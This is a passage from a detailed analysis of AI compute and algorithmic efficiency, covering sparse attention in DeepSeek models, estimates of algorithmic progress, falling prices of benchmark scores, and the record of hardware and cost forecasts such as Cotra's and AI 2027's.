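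The other way to use the savings is to run larger batches, but each user needs a separate cache. With 8,500 tokens of context each, 10,000 users need 3 terabytes of cache, which takes 5.2 milliseconds to read at every step. That is six times as long as reading the weights, and it reduces the gain over the dense model from a factor of 31 to about 5.

### Sparse attention

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a form of attention that uses less compute. A small component called the lightning indexer first computes a rough relevance score for every earlier token. The model then applies full attention only to the k tokens with the highest scores.

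In *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026), the computation for the main attention grows with L × k instead of L², where L is the length of the input and k is the number of tokens each query attends to. With 128,000 tokens of context and a k of 2,000, it handles a sixty-fourth as many tokens at each decode step. The indexer's computation still grows with L², but each comparison takes little compute because it uses much shorter lists of numbers.

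The memory saving is smaller than you would expect from that sixty-fourth. Any token might be relevant later, so the system has to keep the whole cache, and the indexer has to read something about every token. The coding agent from the earlier cost model has an 8.3-gigabyte cache. Suppose the indexer's own data takes a fifth as much space.

- The agent's cache grows from 8.3 to 10 gigabytes.
- Each step reads about 1.7 gigabytes instead of 8.3.
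- A GB200 rack could produce roughly 60,000 tokens a second for such agents instead of 15,000, if the indexer's arithmetic doesn't slow it down.

At that point the rack has no room for more caches, so still cheaper attention would not let it serve more users.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also deals with capacity. The model's layers alternate between two kinds of attention. One merges the cache entries of every m tokens into one and then selects k of the merged entries, and the model keeps a few recent tokens uncompressed to preserve nearby detail. The other compresses the cache much more heavily. DeepSeek credits this design with making inputs of a million tokens practical.

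Skipping tokens could harm quality, but only tests on inputs longer than k tokens would reveal it, because the model skips nothing on shorter ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 allows a fair test because DeepSeek built it by adding sparse attention to its previous model, V3.1-Terminus, through further training, with no other change to the architecture. A difference between the two on long inputs would come from sparse attention or from the extra training. DeepSeek used the method again in V4, which suggests that it found any loss of quality acceptable.

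Nvidia also reduced the computing resources that attention needs by replacing most of it in Nemotron 3 Ultra with Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. Dally considers such layers poor at recalling details from long inputs, so hybrid models keep some ordinary attention. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports 4.8 times the throughput of Kimi K2.6 on GB200 chips, with 8,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output, and similar accuracy on reasoning and agent tests. Nemotron has 1.7 times as many active parameters as Kimi, so the gain can't have come from less arithmetic in the experts. Some of it may have come from software, because Nvidia ran Nemotron on its own inference program and Kimi on vLLM.

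## Algorithmic progress and the falling price of a given capability

Better data, model designs and training methods let a developer reach the same level of performance with less computing. Central estimates of this algorithmic progress range from about threefold to sixfold a year, with very wide uncertainty. The price of a given benchmark score has fallen faster, by about five- to tenfold a year.

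### Inferring efficiency from past models

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency by comparing models from different years. If a 2023 model reaches a certain score after 10^24 training operations and a 2024 model reaches it after 2.5 × 10^23, efficiency has risen fourfold. Real models rarely have the same score, so researchers fit a curve that relates performance to computing and date, then use it to calculate how much the computing needed for a fixed performance falls each year.

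In 2024 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues did this for hundreds of language models. The computing needed halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year, for a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Parker Whitfill later argued that the true gain might be about ten times smaller. Developers tend to use their best methods in their largest training runs, so fitting a curve can attribute to the methods some of the improvement that came from extra computing.

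Most benchmarks also become too easy within a year or two, which makes long comparisons difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test are comparable as long as other models link their tests. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

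The next step relates capability to the training operations F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, Ho and his co-authors used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained at several sizes with the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the computing adds about 0.39 to capability. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year's rise with computing alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as many operations, so efficiency improved roughly sixfold a year.

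The estimate depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Model family | k | Yearly fall in computing needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7–50 |

The lowest k gives the fastest algorithmic progress because, if computing helps less, algorithms must explain more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. At sixfold a year, a thousandfold gain in training efficiency would take just under four years, but the lower end of the range allows for no progress.

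Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year in total, so by this estimate algorithms account for slightly more than half of the growth and extra computing for the rest. The calculation also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing in small and large training runs.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested that assumption by trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain one component at a time. They started with a small Transformer, the attention-based design behind most current language models. Using a method called ablation, they replaced each modern component in turn with its older version and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the computing needed by less than a factor of two.

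Together, the tested changes gave a 7.9-fold gain. They included the switch from an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token after another. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlap. Even with generous allowances for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens, the total at this scale stayed below a hundredfold.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's loss fell faster as computing grew. It needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to typical budgets for notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the gains look like this:

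| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between parameters and data | 3.7 times |
| Other changes counted | 2.6 times |
| All together | 3,360 times |

The second change corrected a 2020 rule from Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which put too much of any increase in computing into parameters. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Like the switch to the Transformer, this correction saves a larger share of computing in larger training runs.

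The reconstruction comes within a factor of 6.5 of the 2024 estimate, but it depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two designs' scaling rates by 25% moves the total to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. The experiments also left out data, for which the MIT study allowed at most a factor of three. That allowance fits poorly with *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which compared model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with datasets from the same period and found that better data had contributed more than better recipes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that relaxing the usual assumptions can change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

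Scale dependence matters for forecasts because measured progress depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with more computing every year and discover nothing new. Its efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year if the baseline is an LSTM, which falls further behind as computing grows. There is no measured progress if the baseline is a dense Transformer, because the advantage over it stays twofold. The MIT formula makes the Chinchilla correction worth 3.7-fold at 2023 budgets but about 130-fold at 10^26 operations, though no leading developer would still use the rule it replaced. A large part of the historical trend may therefore be unavailable to someone starting from a 2026 model.

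Making a fixed capability cheaper also means training with less computing. To match a 10^26-operation model with 10^23 operations, a developer needs methods that work well at 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for very small training runs of about 10^16 operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts. Developers with little computing may also overlook a method that helps only in large runs.

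Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this problem is small for the figures that AI companies use themselves. They probably compare new methods with models only a few months old, so the reference model has little time to fall behind. That seems right for short comparisons, but companies have not published the data needed to check it. The argument also doesn't apply to an estimate that starts with the LSTMs of 2012.

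### Kaplan's account of recent progress

In December 2026 Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of that year's Claude models used fewer than 10^26 training operations. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that count includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models used considerably fewer. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment there that this is true only of "most" models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

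In an earlier statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Anthropic said that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet also took less than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. But upper limits for two years don't show how much the actual number of operations changed, so nobody can calculate a yearly efficiency gain from them.

Kaplan's comparison of pretraining loss with capability is more informative. Pretraining is the text-prediction stage, so its loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index:

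| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text about equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores below o1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Experiments that measure only loss, such as the MIT ablations, miss this kind of progress.

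Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found a similar pattern in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Among open models that predict text equally well, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the recent progress in open models therefore came from something other than better pretraining.

Not all algorithmic progress has made a given capability cheaper. Reinforcement learning takes computing too, and models such as o1 and o3 write long chains of reasoning before they answer. According to one estimate cited in the MIT study, switching to reasoning models has roughly the same effect as ten times as much pretraining, but each answer costs substantially more. A developer can therefore spend less on training while users pay more for inference.

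Outside evidence supports Kaplan on the role of computing. The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing used for training as the cause, and guessed that it was AI's help with research (Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The faster pace may apply only to well-specified tasks that software can grade. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also expects AI's growing role in algorithm research to speed up progress, even without much larger training runs.

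### The price of a benchmark score

Another way to measure progress is to track what users pay to reach a given benchmark score. Gundlach and colleagues did this in *The Price of Progress*, revised in March 2026. They took the lowest price on offer for each model from the Internet Archive's copies of Artificial Analysis' website, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model had used, according to Epoch AI's benchmark records. This gives the price of running the whole benchmark.

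They then fitted

ln(price) = β0 + β1 × ln(Y / (1 − Y)) + β2 × t

where Y is the share of questions the model got right and t is the time in years. Holding Y constant, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β2) each year. For the main results, they removed every model that was worse than an earlier one on both price and score.

The three benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix real software bugs.

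| | GPQA-Diamond | AIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly price fall, all models | 5.3 times | 11.7 times | 4.7 times |
| 90% interval | 2.4–11.5 | 5.3–25.9 | 0.7–32 |
| Open models only | 4.6 times | 4.7 times | – |
| Open models, without hardware gains | 3.2 times | 3.3 times | – |

The software result is weak because it comes from 13 data points and its interval includes a rise in price. For GPQA-Diamond and AIME, the researchers used open models to separate technical progress from competition. Any cloud company can run an open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of computing. Dividing the first row by the third gives a factor of about 1.15 for competition on GPQA-Diamond and 2.5 on AIME. These factors also include any technical progress that only the closed developers made.

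Without the effect of cheaper hardware, the price still falls about threefold a year, a drop attributed to algorithms. This remainder includes everything else that makes a token or an answer cheaper, such as better inference software and shorter number formats. The researchers compare it with a separate study of energy use, which found a 3.1-fold efficiency gain with hardware held constant. But that gain took from 2023 to 2025, so it was only about 1.8-fold a year.

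The choice of models matters even more. With all 72 data points for open models on GPQA-Diamond included, the price at a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the hardware gain alone. Removing the dominated models is reasonable for a buyer who wants the cheapest way to get a score, but it leaves only models that were an improvement in some respect when they appeared. The threefold figure therefore describes the best of the market rather than the typical developer.

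### Why estimates range from 9 to 900 times a year

In an earlier Epoch AI study from 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the price of matching an older model's score on a benchmark fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the model and benchmark. Each estimate uses the price of the cheapest model that later matched the score.

Much of the spread comes from converting price declines over short periods into yearly rates. A tenfold fall over a little more than a year is a yearly rate of about ninefold. The same fall over about four months is a yearly rate of about 900-fold, though the buyer saves the same amount. A rate that high lasts only until the first few cheap models have arrived. If it continued for a second year, a price that started at $1,000 would fall to about a tenth of a cent.

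*The Price of Progress* notes other differences from Epoch AI's analysis, which tracked the price per token and so doesn't reflect that newer models often use more tokens per question. Epoch AI's data also began earlier, when the market was very new, and included far fewer models per benchmark.

Harder milestones seem to get cheaper faster. *The Price of Progress* reports that the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The first model to reach a score is often expensive because it is large and inefficient, so there is plenty to improve. Most of that improvement has already happened for scores that small models reached years ago. In a forecast that starts with the leading models of 2026, the high rates are relevant at first, but the decline would probably slow well before prices had fallen a thousandfold.

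### What may exaggerate the fall

The price of reaching a benchmark score can fall faster than the price of the ability it is meant to measure, because developers can train small models on problems that resemble the benchmark and some benchmark questions end up in training data. A critic raised this objection to *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post about matching capabilities that others have already reached. The critic converted several of the post's results into cost reductions of 16- to 26-fold a year and thought they overstated progress, partly because later models were more likely to be tuned for benchmarks, but also considered threefold a year too low.

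In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model learns faster than it could from ordinary text, but somebody has to build the large one first. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the threefold yearly gain in inference, and that this gain has little to do with the similar-looking estimates for training. Ho and his co-authors left distilled models out of their sixfold estimate for this reason.

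Distillation can make the capabilities of 2026's leading models cheaper for users, because those models already exist and no one has to pay for the teacher again. It can't make the next frontier model cheaper in the same way, because that model has no better teacher. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference, because following also includes copying proven methods and buying similar training data.

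A company may sell tokens at a loss to win customers. *The Price of Progress* excludes free offers, but its data don't show whether a regular price is below cost. A constant subsidy would not affect the trend. But if a company charged twice its costs in 2024 and half its costs in 2025, its price would fall fourfold without any technical progress. The data also stop in November 2025, before rising chip rents put pressure on providers to charge more.

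If tokens become ten times cheaper but a model uses five times as many per task, the price of the task only halves. *The Price of Progress* accounts for this by measuring the price of running whole benchmarks, which is a good reason to trust its lower figures over those based on token prices alone.

### Why the best model costs more to use

While the price of a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can happen at once because the price of a fixed score is set by the cheapest model that reaches it, while the best available model changes whenever a new one sets a record. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly higher score needs a hundred times as much of it, achieving the record score costs ten times as much as before.

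In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task in December 2024 to run o3's most expensive setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. Higher spending also accounts for some of the progress in scores. With cost held constant, GPQA-Diamond scores among the best-value models improved only about half as fast. AIME scores improved only about 15% more slowly, perhaps because reinforcement learning had raised them without making each answer much more expensive.

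A company that always uses the best model may pay more over time, even as every older capability becomes cheap. Reinforcement learning may also become more expensive, since it requires the newest model to attempt huge numbers of tasks.

### One price from 2024 to 2025, and what hardware contributed

The AIME data show how quickly a price can change. At one point, a model that cost $0.10 to run on the benchmark did about as well as one that had cost $1.00 three months earlier. Over the whole period, the average was much slower. If a given AIME score cost $1.00 in April 2024 and followed the fitted trend, its price 19 months later would break down as follows:

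| Source of the fall | Factor over 19 months | Price after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting price, April 2024 | – | $1.00 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.8 | $0.57 |
| Algorithms and inference software | 6.5 | $0.09 |
| Competition and other differences between open and closed models | 4.2 | $0.02 |

The total price drop is about 49-fold, which already includes hardware improvements. A forecaster can therefore use the total price trend alone or multiply separate estimates for hardware and algorithms, but combining the total with a hardware trend would count hardware twice.

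The hardware factor is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* assumes that the cost of a given hardware performance falls 30% a year, which makes hardware 1.43 times as cost-effective each year. The title of its source, a 2024 Epoch AI article, instead gives a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3. Using that factor would raise the remainder for open models on GPQA-Diamond from 3.2 to 3.5. Using Epoch AI's later estimate, a 49% yearly rise for chips sold between 2023 and 2025, would lower it from 3.2 to 3.1.

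All three figures use peak performance. In benchmarks of running systems, newer chips improved much more than their peak performance did, mostly because of memory. Some of the threefold gain credited to algorithms may therefore be hardware progress that peak figures don't capture. Combining a measured gain in tokens per dollar with the full threefold gain could count that progress twice.

Training and inference gains also overlap. In a well-balanced training run, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of the number of training operations. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with a sixth of the training operations, the model can have about 2.4 times fewer parameters and need about 2.4 times less arithmetic per token. That is reasonably close to the threefold yearly gain in prices, although the square-root relationship may not hold when developers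 use distillation or train small models for longer. Under that relationship, a thousandfold cut in training operations would reduce the arithmetic per token only about 32-fold.

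## Forecasts and their record

Recent forecasts that combine better chips with better models mostly put the possible gain between a hundredfold and a thousandfold. Few measure operations per dollar, and some give no date. Older forecasts were roughly right about the price of computing, but they greatly underestimated algorithmic progress and overestimated progress in transistor density and new kinds of memory.

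### A thousandfold in ten years

The boldest dated claim is in *AI+HW 2035*, by Chen and colleagues at universities and companies including Nvidia, Google, AMD, OpenAI and SK hynix. The paper defines success as a thousandfold improvement in the efficiency of training and inference within ten years of 2026, which means doubling efficiency every year. At the pace Dally reported for Nvidia's chips from 2012 to 2024, the gain over ten years would be about 380-fold.

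The thousandfold figure is a goal, not the result of a calculation. The executive summary lists ways to reach it, such as stacking memory and processors, simpler models, low-precision training and better compilers, but does not estimate the gain from each. Nobody can therefore check whether the gains multiply to a thousand or whether some of them overlap. Stacked memory and low-precision numbers, for example, both reduce the energy needed to move data.

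Chen and colleagues measure "intelligence per joule", meaning task performance per unit of energy. This is like measuring cost at fixed capability, but with energy in place of money, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose that better models cut the operations needed for a task 32-fold and better chips cut the energy per operation 32-fold. Energy per task then falls about a thousandfold. But if chips still cost the same per operation and electricity was 10% of the original cost, the task becomes only about 35 times cheaper. Intelligence also has no agreed unit, so the score in 2036 will depend on which benchmark the scorer picks.

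### Dally's projection

Dally made a rougher projection in November 2024, at a workshop on the electricity use of data centres. On top of his tenfold gain from hardware, he expected a gain of 10 to 100 times from more efficient and specialised models, for a combined gain of 100 to 1,000 times, but he did not say by when.

The whole hardware gain would be on top of the 2026 baseline, because Dally's chart of past progress already includes Blackwell. The model gain is measured from the models of 2024, and developers have already achieved some of it. If algorithms make a given capability three times cheaper each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated for open models, developers had achieved almost all of the lower figure, a tenfold gain, by late 2026.

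Small specialised models are also less relevant to general-purpose AI, since they are cheap partly because they can do only one kind of task. The two parts of the projection may overlap, since sparsity and shorter numbers involve both the chip and the model.

### McKinsey's percentages

In July 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey examined 13 technologies and estimated how much each of the leading ones could cut the cost per token of inference. A 90% cut is a tenfold gain in cost-performance.

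| Method | Cost cut | Equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits and pruned weights | 85–95% | 6.7–20 times |
| 3D packaging with hybrid bonding | 80–90% | 5–10 times |
| Custom inference chips | 70–80% | 3.3–5 times |
| All three, if independent | 99.1–99.9% | 110–1,000 times |

McKinsey nevertheless expects a combined gain of at most 100 times, which is below even the bottom of the range in the last row. Overlap between the gains probably explains most of the difference, because shorter numbers, stacked memory and custom chips all relieve the same bottleneck in moving data.

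For example, suppose that a chip spends 90% of its time reading memory and 10% on other work. A method that makes reading ten times as fast cuts the total time to 19% of the original, a gain of 5.3 times. Adding a second method that speeds up reading by the same factor cuts the total to 10.9%, a gain of 9.2 times rather than the 28 times found by multiplying the two gains, because the other work takes as long as before.

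The separate figures also look high for 2026 systems. McKinsey's example of using fewer bits is a move from 16 bits to 4, which raises throughput two- to fourfold, but Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 already run largely in 4 bits. In the earlier cost model, ten times the memory bandwidth made a coding agent's tokens at most 2.8 times cheaper, a 64% cut. OpenAI's custom chip, Jalapeño, produced about as many tokens per dollar as Rubin.

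McKinsey sells advice to the semiconductor industry and invites readers of the article to contact that part of its business, so it has a commercial reason to present these technologies as promising. However, its combined estimate is more cautious than its individual ones. McKinsey expects conventional silicon to improve by only one or two orders of magnitude, with diminishing gains, and doesn't assume that photonic or brain-like computers will contribute before 2030.

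### How much room is left

Other estimates address how far chips are from physical limits but don't predict how fast engineers will approach them. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm. That figure comes from Ho and colleagues' 200-fold estimate, so it isn't independent evidence.

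Forethought's larger figure, about six orders of magnitude, is the gap between 2025 chips and Landauer's bound, assuming an 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits. Conventional chips can't get near that bound, so the figure is of little use for forecasting the next few generations.

Forethought estimates that software efficiency could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude. It assumes that a person learns with about 10^24 operations over a lifetime and that training a future GPT-6 would take 10^29, a gap of five orders of magnitude. Data and algorithms better than the brain's could add another 4 to 10, for a total of 9 to 15.

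The result depends on the assumed size of the training run. If the run took 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, the gap to a human lifetime would shrink to two orders of magnitude and the total to between six and twelve. Even six would leave plenty of room for a thousandfold gain, but the calculation relies on a loose comparison between operations in a computer and in a brain.

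### Cotra's price forecast

The best-documented older forecast of computing prices comes from a 2020 model of AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when developers could afford enough computing to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling about a millionfold. At that rate, a thousandfold fall would take about 25 years.

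*Transformative AI and Compute*, an outline of the model, lists the gains that Cotra expected over about 20 years:

- a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors
- a factor of 6 from chips designed for deep learning
- a factor of 2 from spreading research costs over longer production runs
- a factor of 2 from chips that stay useful for longer, so that buyers can spread the price over more years
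- a factor of 2 from larger scale, greater specialisation and further optimisation

The factors multiply to 144, while halving the cost every 2.5 years for 20 years would give 256. Cotra attributed the rest to unknown improvements and possible new kinds of hardware, such as optical computing. Two of the factors depend on slower technical progress, which would let chips become cheaper once they stop becoming much faster. Old chips did keep their value in 2026, but because of the shortage rather than slower progress.

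Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* examines when progress will level off by modelling a GPU's performance from physical features such as the size of its transistors. It argues that transistors will probably stop shrinking before their key dimensions fall below 0.7 nanometres.

Cotra's 2022 update raised the starting point for 2025 about tenfold. The first version had used an older chip, a rental price that large companies could beat by a factor of two or three, and a utilisation of one-third instead of a half. Later that year, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier contests) answered similar questions in a tournament about existential risks. Hadshar converted their answers to Cotra's units in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The superforecasters expected prices to halve only every 4.1 years, so a thousandfold gain would take 41 years.

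| Forecast or estimate | Operations per dollar |
|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 forecast for 2025 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Superforecasters' 2022 forecast for 2024 | 7 × 10^17 |
| Cotra's 2022 forecast for 2025 | 3.8 × 10^18 |
| Renting an H100 in October 2025 | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| Owning the average AI chip sold in late 2025 | 3.4 × 10^18 |

The last two rows are rough calculations for 16-bit arithmetic at half of peak throughput. The rental figure uses the one-year contract price of $1.70 an hour. The ownership figure starts from Epoch AI's measured performance per dollar and assumes five years of constant use and the same additional costs as the earlier rack budget. Neither figure adjusts for inflation.

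Cotra's first forecast was too low by a factor of less than three when compared with rents, and the second was too high by a factor of more than three. Compared with the cost of ownership, the first was too low by a factor of more than eight and the second was nearly right. Hadshar judged both Cotra's revised figure and the superforecasters' figure inaccurate as early as 2023, using an Epoch AI estimate that lay outside the superforecasters' 90% interval. The superforecasters' figure is much more accurate when compared with rents, but their question was about purchase prices. Some of them also used outdated data and predicted future prices higher than those already available to buyers.

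Computing per dollar has improved faster since the forecasts were made than they predicted. Halving the price of computing every 2.5 years means 32% more computing per dollar each year, and halving it every 4.1 years means 18%. Epoch AI measured 49% a year for 2023 to 2025. However, three years that include the Blackwell launch are not enough to refute a forecast for the rest of the century, and Cotra's rate almost exactly matches the trend among 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. According to Hadshar, Cotra called the hardware forecasts the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken" because the report drew on no industry forecasts or interviews with hardware experts.

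### AI 2027's compute forecast

Romeo Dean's April 2025 forecast for AI 2027 covers a much shorter period. It measures computing in H100 equivalents, each being the bit-weighted performance of one H100. AI 2027 forecasts that the total cost of owning one equivalent will fall from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027, a 3.3-fold gain in four years, or about 35% a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take 23 years.

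So far, Dean's price forecast has been slightly too cautious. Dean expected the cost of an H100 equivalent to fall by a factor of 1.6 between 2024 and 2025. In Epoch AI's data, performance per dollar rose by a factor of 1.91 between those years, though that figure covers only the chips, while Dean's includes everything needed to run them. The forecast for 2026 may prove too optimistic, because memory, servers and chip rents have all become more expensive.

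Dean also expected the data-centre power needed per H100 equivalent to fall to 550 watts by 2027. By the earlier figures, a GB300 counts as 3.8 equivalents and already needs about 550 watts for each. An average that also includes older chips is harder to bring down to that level. If the comparison used 16-bit arithmetic, a GB300 would count as only about 2.5 equivalents and need 840 watts for each.

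Dean attributed most of the growth in the world's computing to making more chips, and production has kept up with the forecast. The forecast implied that annual output would grow about 2.3-fold from 2025 to 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The AI 2027 team now expects slower growth than it predicted in 2025, mainly because of a bottleneck in the machines that print the finest chip patterns.

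### The largest miss was in algorithms

Cotra's price forecast was more accurate than her forecast of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed her model in 2026, drawing on John Crox's report card for a later version by Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson came close on the price of computing and how much companies would spend. But they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimated the actual annual gain at 200%, or threefold.

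That yearly error compounds. After five years, growth of 30% a year gives a 3.7-fold gain and tripling every year gives a 243-fold gain, so the forecast is 65 times too low. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the estimated date of AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the 2012 score of a model called AlexNet. The most efficient 2019 model needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, of 2 to 3.5 years per halving, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad ability.

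That adjustment was reasonable, but it went in the wrong direction. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and progress tends to be much faster at the frontier, where developers have not yet found the obvious improvements. Benchmark prices have also fallen fastest for the highest scores. Cotra had also warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

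The superforecasters were usually more conservative than Cotra, but they expected faster algorithmic progress. They predicted that the computing needed for a given result would halve every 1.6 years, an efficiency gain of 54% a year. Their question covered only image recognition, so the two forecasts aren't strictly comparable, but both were far below a threefold gain a year.

### Transistors, memory and energy since 2021

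Forecasts about particular technologies have a different record. In late 2021 a detailed online essay argued that chips could still improve a lot. Transistor density had doubled every 2.5 years for half a century, industry roadmaps allowed roughly another 20-fold improvement for GPUs by about 2028, and engineers might later stack a hundred layers of logic. Several new kinds of memory could replace DRAM, which had almost stopped getting denser.

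The essay's author graded it four years later. Density had fallen well behind the predicted doubling every 2.5 years. That rate implies a fourfold rise between late 2020 and late 2025, but the densest chips on sale had improved by only about 35%. The comparison is somewhat harsh because it starts with an unusually dense Apple chip and ends just before the first 2-nanometre products. The new memories had done worse. There was little news of most of them, and the most developed, Intel and Micron's 3D XPoint, had been discontinued. Stacked logic remained too speculative to judge, and makers had mostly used taller stacks of ordinary DRAM.

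DRAM density kept doubling about once a decade, though the author had expected it to stop. AI chips also improved more than the author had expected, so much that their performance was no longer a good indicator of progress in transistors.

Jacob Cannell's physical argument about wires implied that GPUs had little room to improve. In the discussion of that essay, he gave a 65% chance that standard AI chips would do about 10 times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of about 100 times as many. He expected roughly a factor of 2 to come from the manufacturing process and 5 from better low-precision arithmetic.

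The natural baseline is Nvidia's A100, the leading chip at the time, which could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 400 watts.

| Chip and precision | Operations per joule | Compared with the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 7.8 × 10^11 | 1 |
| GB200, 16-bit | 2.1 × 10^12 | 2.7 times |
| GB200, 4-bit | 8.3 × 10^12 | 11 times |

The tenfold gain looks unlikely by 2028 if precision is held fixed, but it had already happened when Blackwell arrived if the newer chip is measured with 4-bit arithmetic. The 4-bit measure is closer to what Cannell meant because he counted on gains from low precision, though the A100 could also do some work at lower precision. On this more generous measure, Rubin would exceed a 20-fold gain even if it drew twice the GB300's power. A hundredfold gain by 2028 looks very unlikely on either measure.

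### Why totals beat their parts

Forecasters have tended to underestimate total performance and to be too optimistic about specific new technologies. Both errors can occur together because a forecast about one technology is wrong if that technology is late, while total performance can still rise through any improvement that works. Suppose ten new memory technologies each have an independent 10% chance of success within a decade. Each one will probably fail, but there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds.

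The 2021 essay mistakenly treated the candidates' chances of success as independent. New kinds of memory share many obstacles, such as low yields and competition from a cheap product that factories already make in huge volumes. The essay's author concluded that having ten candidates had helped less than expected and that the most ordinary solution usually wins.

Judging by this record, the newer forecasts are most doubtful where they depend on one difficult technology arriving on time. Chen and colleagues rely heavily on dense stacking, and hybrid bonding is the largest hardware item in McKinsey's list. If both are late, engineers may find the gain elsewhere, as they did after 2021. But the biggest replacement then came from using shorter numbers, and the step from 16 bits to 4 can't be repeated.

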